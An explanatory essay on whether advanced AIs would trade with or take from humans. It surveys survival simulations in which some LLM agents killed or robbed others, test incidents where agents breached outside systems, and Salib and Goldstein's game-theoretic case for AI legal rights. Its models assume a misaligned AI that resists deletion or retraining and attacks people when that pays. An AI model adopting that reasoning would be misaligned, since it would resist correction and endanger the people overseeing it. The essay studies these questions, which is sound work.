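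The paperclip AI might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of serving it. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power, so it would keep gathering more. He admits that his result fails for an AI that can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. An AI that could make exact copies of itself would also have less to fear, because the copies would share its goal. Thompson sets Gans's argument aside because he assumes an AI strong enough to control any others it creates.

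Even if AIs restrained themselves, people could give them power. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for the economics website VoxEU, Gans calls this the greater risk, because someone might set out to build an AI that acquires power and succeed.

Gans also goes too far in concluding that people can't end up worse off if AIs obtain resources only through voluntary trade. The companies that outbid the tenant for his land traded voluntarily with his landlord, but the tenant could no longer feed himself.

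### What AI agents do when they can rob or trade

Researchers have built small simulated worlds where language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, control agents that need energy or food to survive. These experiments can show whether the agents take from one another when they have the chance.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way of finding more. Each agent used at least one unit per turn and died when it reached zero. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but included no instruction to survive.

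| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The last column shows trials that didn't call the situation a game. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. The agents couldn't produce anything, so they had nothing to gain from leaving each other alive to trade. Killing was the best way to stay alive, yet three of these six models never killed, and a fourth didn't when the situation was called a game. The payoffs alone therefore don't predict what these agents do.

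The models also differed in a longer experiment by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. They could also send each other credits and vote on new laws. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

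| Model controlling the agents | Survivors out of ten | Level of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Medium |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme |

The Grok agents committed 183 crimes, according to Fortune (2026), and all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, although they committed hardly any crimes. Akkil and colleagues give figures for one run of each town but say that other runs followed the same general pattern. Their crime count combines theft with punches and arson, so it doesn't show how often agents stole for gain.

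In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents earned energy by answering exam questions and used it up with every word they generated. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody would earn anything from it. Only one agent did so, four times in total, and only when the instructions told each agent to maximise its own energy. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the saboteur received nothing from the sabotage, so a selfish agent had little reason to spend energy on it.

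Trade can also emerge without instructions. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave groups of six agents energy that ran down daily and let them transfer it to one another. Agents with no work to do made no transfers, while those in 12 other groups, who could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, made 86 in total, including some loans. The agents couldn't rob one another, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred theft.

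Zhang and Shang's study does show how some agents used power over others' work. In half of those 12 groups, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the rest a computer assigned them at random. The leaders gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. But they also left fewer days with no work assigned, and agents' longest spells without work became shorter. Leaders and candidates also traded access to work for votes.

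An older experiment is closer to Thompson's choice between trading, plundering and taxing. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine GPT-3.5 agents some land and food and let them farm, trade or rob. An agent facing a robber could fight back or submit permanently to the robber, who was then supposed to protect it from others. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler.

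This outcome resembles Olson's bandit who settles down, but the rules made it likely. The prompts gave the agents varying degrees of aggression and greed. An agent that submitted could never become independent again, and its followers also came under the new ruler, so the number of independent agents could only fall.

None of these experiments tests Thompson's formula, because none varied the agents' patience or included an agent overwhelmingly stronger than the rest. Most also used models that are now at least a generation old.

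Real incidents provide little evidence on this point either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These incidents show that AI agents can enter other people's systems without permission while pursuing a task, but not whether an agent would steal something it could buy, because the tests didn't offer that choice.

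## Legal rights for AIs as a way to make trade safer than conflict

At present, people can take from AIs instead of trading with them. A company can switch off an AI, retrain it to pursue different goals or keep everything it earns, so the AI can't count on gaining from trade with anyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this insecurity makes violent conflict more likely once AIs are strong enough to fight back. They propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations already have.

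### The current legal position

Under current law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, an AI is the property of whoever creates it. The owner may copy, alter, limit or delete it, and courts and police will act against anyone who interferes. The AI has no rights or duties of its own. It can't sue someone who breaks a promise to it, and its owner can take whatever it receives from a promise that is kept.

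Some American legislators want to prevent AIs from gaining legal rights. Since 2024, Utah law has forbidden government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AIs. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to bar AIs from owning property as well.

One risk of giving AIs legal rights is that a company might let an AI with few assets take the blame for harm the company caused. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, demands that AI never shield those who deploy it from legal responsibility. A law could let AIs own things and still meet this demand by holding the company liable along with the AI.

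### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AGI, by which they mean AI that is at least as capable as people and can carry out long-term plans. They assume that the AGI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers don't want, and moderately powerful, so that an attack on people might succeed or fail.

A company has good reason to replace such an AI. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap is worth much more to the company. The AI can't achieve its goals after the company deletes or retrains it, so it has reason to resist. The government would probably side with the company, which gives the AI reason to disable people in general, not only its owner. A half-hearted attack invites a counterattack, so each side does best to attack as hard as it can.

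In the table, the first number in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is people's. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it gives a better result whatever the other side does. It yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

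This result depends on the order of the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the real order might differ. If leaving each other alone were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape, so the table describes a danger without showing how likely it is.

### Why promising peace is not enough

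Suppose people and the AI sign a contract not to attack each other. No court will be left to enforce it if the AI breaks it and wins, and no AI will be left to sue if people break it and win. The contract leaves every number in the table unchanged, so attacking is still the better option. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help either, because it already expects people to shut it down.

People could instead give the AI a right not to be deleted while still making it work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AI would then get 1,500 by obeying, and people would get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people go on exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. People would be less safe if they stopped exploiting the AI, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking.

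Even this uneasy peace is possible only with certain payoffs. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people must keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions, which together require more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to expect people to withdraw the right, since they could take everything it gains from that right for themselves.

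### How small deals change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three complementary rights. A right to make contracts would let an AI sue anyone who broke a deal with it. A right to own property would stop anyone, including its developer, from confiscating what it earned. A right to sue for deliberate damage would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

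They use Portugal to illustrate the need for secure property. The Inquisition there seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. An arrest could leave a merchant's debts unpaid, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in exchange for some compute. Either side could take what the other provides and then break its promise.

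| | Payoffs if no court enforces the deal | Payoffs if a court enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

Nobody bothers to make a deal without a court to enforce it, because cheating is always more profitable. When a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, keeping the deal is always more profitable.

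Each deal gives each side a payoff of only 3, while a successful attack would give either side 5,000. But the two sides can keep making deals as long as they don't go to war. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

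Courts only have to enforce deals small enough for them to handle. The prospect of further deals then gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, even if courts couldn't stop a war themselves.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting here and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal counted for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300, too little to beat attacking. The amount of trade per year matters more than the total number of deals. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, 84 deals a year, together worth 252 annually, have a total value of 5,040, which beats attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals, so this rate might be easy to reach.

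A harder problem is that the model treats the gains from war as a fixed sum. A victorious AI would control land, power stations and factories that kept producing. If they yielded 300 a year, attacking would be worth 6,000 at the same discount factor, and trade worth 252 a year would no longer be enough to deter it. So repeated trade doesn't settle the earlier question of whether an AI gains more by trading than by taking.

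The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. An AI that had gained 4,998 from trade would get only 2 more by attacking. In reality, it would probably keep many of the chips and much of the wealth it had acquired, unless the war destroyed them. Past trade would then give it no reason to avoid attacking, though the gains it expected from future trade still would.

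If both sides could see when those deals would run out, they would have reason to fight before then. Salib accepts this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). If everyone can foresee a war on a particular date, he says, they will reason backwards and start it now. His argument therefore depends on both sides believing that profitable trade might continue indefinitely. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks whether it would be better not to find out how long human work will stay valuable. Salib concedes that ignorance might help, but on balance he would rather know, because people could use the law to keep trade profitable for longer. For instance, they might grant the first AGI rights only if it followed rules that slowed further AI progress.

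### Trust and timing

Even when lasting trade is worth more than war, both sides can end up fighting. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The more trade is worth, the more each side can suspect the other of planning to attack and still do better by trading.

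| Value of lasting trade to each side | Attacking is better if the other side's chance of attacking is above |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs rights before the AIs are dangerous. People would be giving up AI labor that they could still take without paying, which would be stronger evidence of their intentions than a promise.

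Rights granted to AIs early might be hard to withdraw if they turned out to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly agree to withdraw them if AIs did something frightening, such as trying to seize power. But rights that people can easily withdraw do less to reassure an AI, because it would have to trust people not to punish it for what a different AI had done.

Among people, trade and peace tend to go together. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern groups of people who could not easily replace one another, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could replace its trading partners with machines.

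Salib gives a more unequal example on AXRP. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee. He attributes this mainly to the cost of war and the value of continued trade. But an American government would also have to consider its voters and the reaction of other countries, and an AI might not have to consider either.

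### What people would have to sell

The peace lasts only while people have something an AI wants to buy. At first, people could sell the compute they own, but that trade would end once the AI had bought what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein conclude that lasting safety depends on human labour.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume. Robots still struggle with delicate work such as folding laundry, and AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs. But they think AIs will probably surpass people at every economically valuable task, after which trade would depend on comparative advantage.

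Their example is an AI that wants above all to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but the compute it uses to steer a maintenance robot is unavailable for finding primes. It therefore hires people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. As the AI gets better at finding primes, its compute becomes more valuable to it, and so does people's help.

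As in Smith's argument, this works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Salib and Goldstein accept that a shortage of chips would meet this condition but a shortage of energy would not. An AI short of energy would do best to take over the world's power production and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark".

They hope that a more capable AI would escape this shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips instead. That could happen, but more chips need more electricity, so the AI might run short of energy again. It might also want the land people live on. A more capable AI's scarcest input could still be something people need.

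Salib agreed with Filan that people might also take too much effort to instruct, or earn too little to live on. Giving AIs legal rights can make it safe for them to hire people, but it can't ensure that hiring people is worthwhile.

### If AIs came to own nearly everything

AIs that can work day and night and keep their earnings might soon own most of the world's property. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could still be extremely rich. They compare people to low-income countries that grew quickly by trading with richer ones, and they think AI would supply medicines and inventions that would also make people more productive when working for one another. If people owned only 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would have ten times what they have today.

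But the amount of land doesn't grow a thousandfold, and AIs with property rights could outbid people for it, as companies outbid the tenant in the earlier example. People like him could starve even if humans and AIs kept the peace that Salib and Goldstein want.

Limits on AI rights could slow this accumulation. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to improve their own abilities, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They make no firm recommendation on whether AIs should vote, but they note that foreign companies can own property and make contracts without voting. They also note that governments tax these companies without taking nearly everything. A government could tax AIs the same way and give people the proceeds. But if it taxed them too heavily, AIs would have less to lose by attacking.

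### Why companies might not build such AIs

Companies pay to develop AIs because they expect to keep what the AIs produce. Suppose an AI costs 100 to train and will produce 150. A company that keeps everything makes a profit of 50. If the AI keeps half, the company gets 75 and loses 25, so it would do better not to build the AI.

Salib and Goldstein accept that companies are unlikely to give misaligned AIs their own bank accounts unless the law requires it. They also suggest that people might get more valuable work out of AIs by bargaining with them than by dominating them. If the AI produced 220 because it could keep half, the company would get 110 and make a profit of 10, which is still less than 50. The company would therefore grant the rights only if it couldn't get most of the work without doing so.

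Companies underestimate the case for rights because they would suffer only part of the harm from a war. A company that deletes a misaligned AI gets the whole benefit of the replacement, but the AI may harm everyone if it fights back. This is a good argument for legally requiring companies to give AIs rights, though developers could move to countries without such a requirement. A requirement would also encourage companies to make better-behaved AIs, because an AI that shared its company's goals would have little reason to keep its earnings for itself.

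### Rights that strengthen an AI before it attacks

An AI with money could buy chips, weapons or political influence, then attack when it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can hardly make conflict more likely, because in their model an AI strong enough to threaten people will attack anyway if it has no rights. Giving it rights would at worst delay the fight. An AI already too strong to need people would attack with or without rights, and rights wouldn't make a truly weak AI dangerous.

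They concede that delay could make the conflict worse if the AI used the time to become far stronger. If people had a 50% chance of winning now and a 1% chance later, granting rights would improve their prospects only if the resulting peace had about a 50% chance of lasting. If an AI without rights had only a 20% chance of attacking, people would already have a 90% chance of avoiding defeat, and the peace would need about a 90% chance of lasting to improve on that. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on how dangerous AIs would be without them, and the payoff table assumes that danger.

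The reply about weak AIs depends partly on how Salib and Goldstein define weakness. They count an AI as already moderately powerful if it needs only some extra resources to become a threat, because it could also get them by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. But people can try to block those routes, whereas they would have promised to protect the AI's lawful earnings.

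Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. It could also require them to disclose how they use their compute. An AI that broke these rules would lose money or be shut out of certain markets. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. These penalties would deter only an AI with something to lose, and they work only while people can impose them.

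People could also make war more harmful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The system would deter the AI much less once the AI had stockpiled enough chips or built factories that people couldn't reach.

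### Shared law without human work

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots obey a shared law than about whether they have the right values. He compares people living among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. She has few skills to sell, so she mainly wants neighbours who respect her property, and they don't need to share her views on how to live. People could similarly live on their savings in a world that robots had made very rich. Hanson's argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't require anyone to want human labour.

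In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal is an AI that will provably always have benign values and create only AIs that share them. Hanson thinks this would require far stricter controls than enforcing contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. People have long experience of enforcing contracts, but nobody has yet proved that an AI's values will stay benign.

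A contract is useful to a weaker party only if someone will enforce it. One of Hanson's readers objected that property is a social and political convention. Retired people keep their houses because police and courts protect them, and they can vote for governments that will keep protecting them. Younger people have reason to support this protection too, because they have parents to think of and expect to grow old themselves. If AIs ran the police and courts, and people could no longer overrule them, people would need some other reason to expect protection.

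Hanson's answer depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. Guive Assadi argues similarly in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with wages and property has something to lose from a revolution, which would threaten the system that protects its assets. An AI that wanted paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy them. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that AIs might hesitate to rob people for fear of being robbed next. Newer models will make today's AIs obsolete, so an AI may come to need the same protection as retired people.

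Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would gain 2 by joining other AIs in seizing what people own. It would be better off refusing if joining raised its chance of losing its own property by more than two percentage points. On this reasoning, people may become safer as AIs grow richer, because each AI has more to lose relative to what it could gain.

AIs could exclude people from the law's protection without weakening it for one another, much as American settlers kept secure titles to their farms while their government took land from Native nations. Few settlers had reason to fear that they would be next. AIs would have more reason to hesitate if AIs of many generations held property and none could be sure that it wouldn't be excluded next. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear, and neither would a group of copies with identical goals, which Salib and Goldstein suggest treating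 as one decision-maker.
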